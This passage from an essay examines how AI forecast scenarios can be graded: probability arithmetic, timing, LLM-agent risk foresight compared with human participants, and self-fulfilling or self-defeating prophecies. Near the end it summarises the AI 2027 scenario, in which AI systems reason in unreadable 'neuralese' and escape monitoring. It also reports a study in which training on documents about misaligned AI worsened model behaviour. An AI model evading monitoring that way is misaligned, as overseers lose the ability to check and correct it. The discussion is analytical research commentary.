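If a story has ten independent details, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, the writer should expect seven to be right, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. Even a good forecaster would therefore normally produce a partly wrong story. The correct details are evidence about the writer's judgement on single factors, but much weaker evidence about the whole combination, which did not occur if any detail was in fact wrong.

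A forecast that is right about one factor and wrong about another can still provide evidence about how the two are linked. Suppose one analyst thinks that China would respond to automated coding with a national AI project in 80 percent of futures, and another thinks 30 percent. If automated coding arrives and the project does not, the first analyst had given that result a 20 percent chance and the second 70 percent. An official who had trusted them equally should now give the first analyst's view a weight of 22 percent and the second's 78 percent. This calculation requires both outcomes, as well as conditional probabilities given in advance, which a story does not provide.

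It is also unclear when the prediction counts as a miss. The story places the Chinese project in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. At 75 percent of the story's pace, the project would be due after 20 months, around December 2026, so in August it was arguably late, but the prediction was not yet wrong. A grader can excuse any missing event this way unless they decide beforehand how late is too late. There is no reason to expect a political decision to be delayed in proportion to a benchmark score. A single figure for pace assumes that all the factors move together, which a study of joint risk needs to test.

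Politics is the weak part of other narratives too. Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted AGI by 2027 and an arms race between the United States and China. *How did Leo do?* (2026) reports a grading done mostly by the language model Claude. The discussion was largely favourable, but one commenter singled out the race with China as a possible miss. Three narratives by people with similar outlooks are a small sample. Still, if writers predict technology better than they predict governments, a story's good technical record is no reason to trust its account of how governments will respond, and the joint risk depends on both the technology and the response.

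### Risks written by language models

Language models can produce many storylines quickly, which might reduce the reliance on one author. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app for arranging assisted death. Six simulated participants, all run on GPT-4.1 mini, had attitudes to AI ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic. Each listed the immediate consequences of a use, then the consequences of those, and finally the effects on society. The researchers ran the procedure 30 times for each use and, after removing benefits and duplicates, had an average of between 27 and 47 risks per run.

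For comparison, 42 domain experts and 42 laypeople did the same exercise individually, some with optional help from AI. Then 290 other experts rated the risks without knowing the source of each one. The table shows the share of ratings that called a risk systemic, meaning that it would affect society widely, and the average likelihood rating from 1 to 5. The human figures combine experts and laypeople.

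| Use | Systemic: agents | Systemic: people alone | Systemic: people with AI | Likelihood: agents | Likelihood: people alone | Likelihood: people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking toy | 86% | 68% | 54% | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| Griefbot | 78% | 52% | 66% | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| Assisted-death app | 78% | 63% | 63% | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.69 |

The agents clearly found more systemic risks. Fröhling and colleagues also state in their summary that the experts' risks, though fewer and less systemic, were judged more likely. The detailed results do not support this for people as a whole. Human risks scored higher on likelihood in only two of the six comparisons, by at most 0.04 points, and the agents' risks scored much higher than those of unaided people for the griefbot. The experts alone might have done better than the combined figures suggest. Different experts rated the agents' risks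 and the human ones, so small gaps mean little.

The agents' lead is also partly due to wording. Their instructions defined a systemic consequence, and they described risks in those terms, for example that lawsuits over avatars would overload courts worldwide. Unaided participants wrote sentences such as "People could lose their jobs". Each of the agents' risks also links a cause to a larger effect, and Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that raters may overestimate the probability of such chains.

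The number of distinct risks levelled off after about 20 runs, and the agents found no environmental risks for any of the four uses. The researchers also interviewed seven specialists, who added 19 risks, including that a child might disclose abuse only to the talking toy. Both specialists who discussed the toy said that its widespread use could add to electronic waste. A group that used agents to fill a table of factors could gain breadth, but it would still need people to look for what is missing, because 30 runs of one model can all miss the same risks.

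### Scenarios that change the outcome

Publishing a scenario can make it more or less likely. The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it will. A warning can also prevent what it predicts if people act on it.

Experiments show that imagining an outcome can change behaviour as well as belief. In a study that Larry Gregory, Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported in 1982, salespeople described the benefits of cable television to some householders in Arizona and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits themselves. About 20 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 percent of the second.

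Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and Lifland, hopes it will have a self-defeating effect. In the scenario, a developer lets its systems reason in "neuralese", internal codes that people cannot read, and loses the ability to monitor them. Alexander hopes that real researchers who face this choice will remember that it doomed humanity in the story. The scenario could also encourage the race it describes, since readers may conclude, as the more aggressive participants in RAND's exercises did, that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

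There is little evidence that either has happened. Antena 3 reports that US Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario when he discussed the arms race with China in a May 2025 interview. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. This shows that the story and its author reached people in power, but not that any of them made different decisions because of them. The same officials were also hearing from companies, intelligence agencies and other researchers.

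AI scenarios can also affect outcomes in a way that other scenarios cannot, because language models learn from published text, including stories about dangerous AI. In January 2026, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues reported training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI behaviour. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse on the researchers' tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small and the researchers added large numbers of synthetic documents, so the result does not show that one scenario could noticeably affect a leading model. Still, it is the clearest experimental evidence that descriptions of AI can help to bring about what they describe.

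These effects make scenarios harder to grade. If a warning leads companies to slow down, the scenario will look too pessimistic even if it was right about what would have happened without the warning. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead addressed this by stating that their forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier that month, members of their organisation published proposals for slowing progress. If governments adopt such proposals and an automated coder arrives later than forecast, a grader will have to estimate when it would have arrived without those policies.
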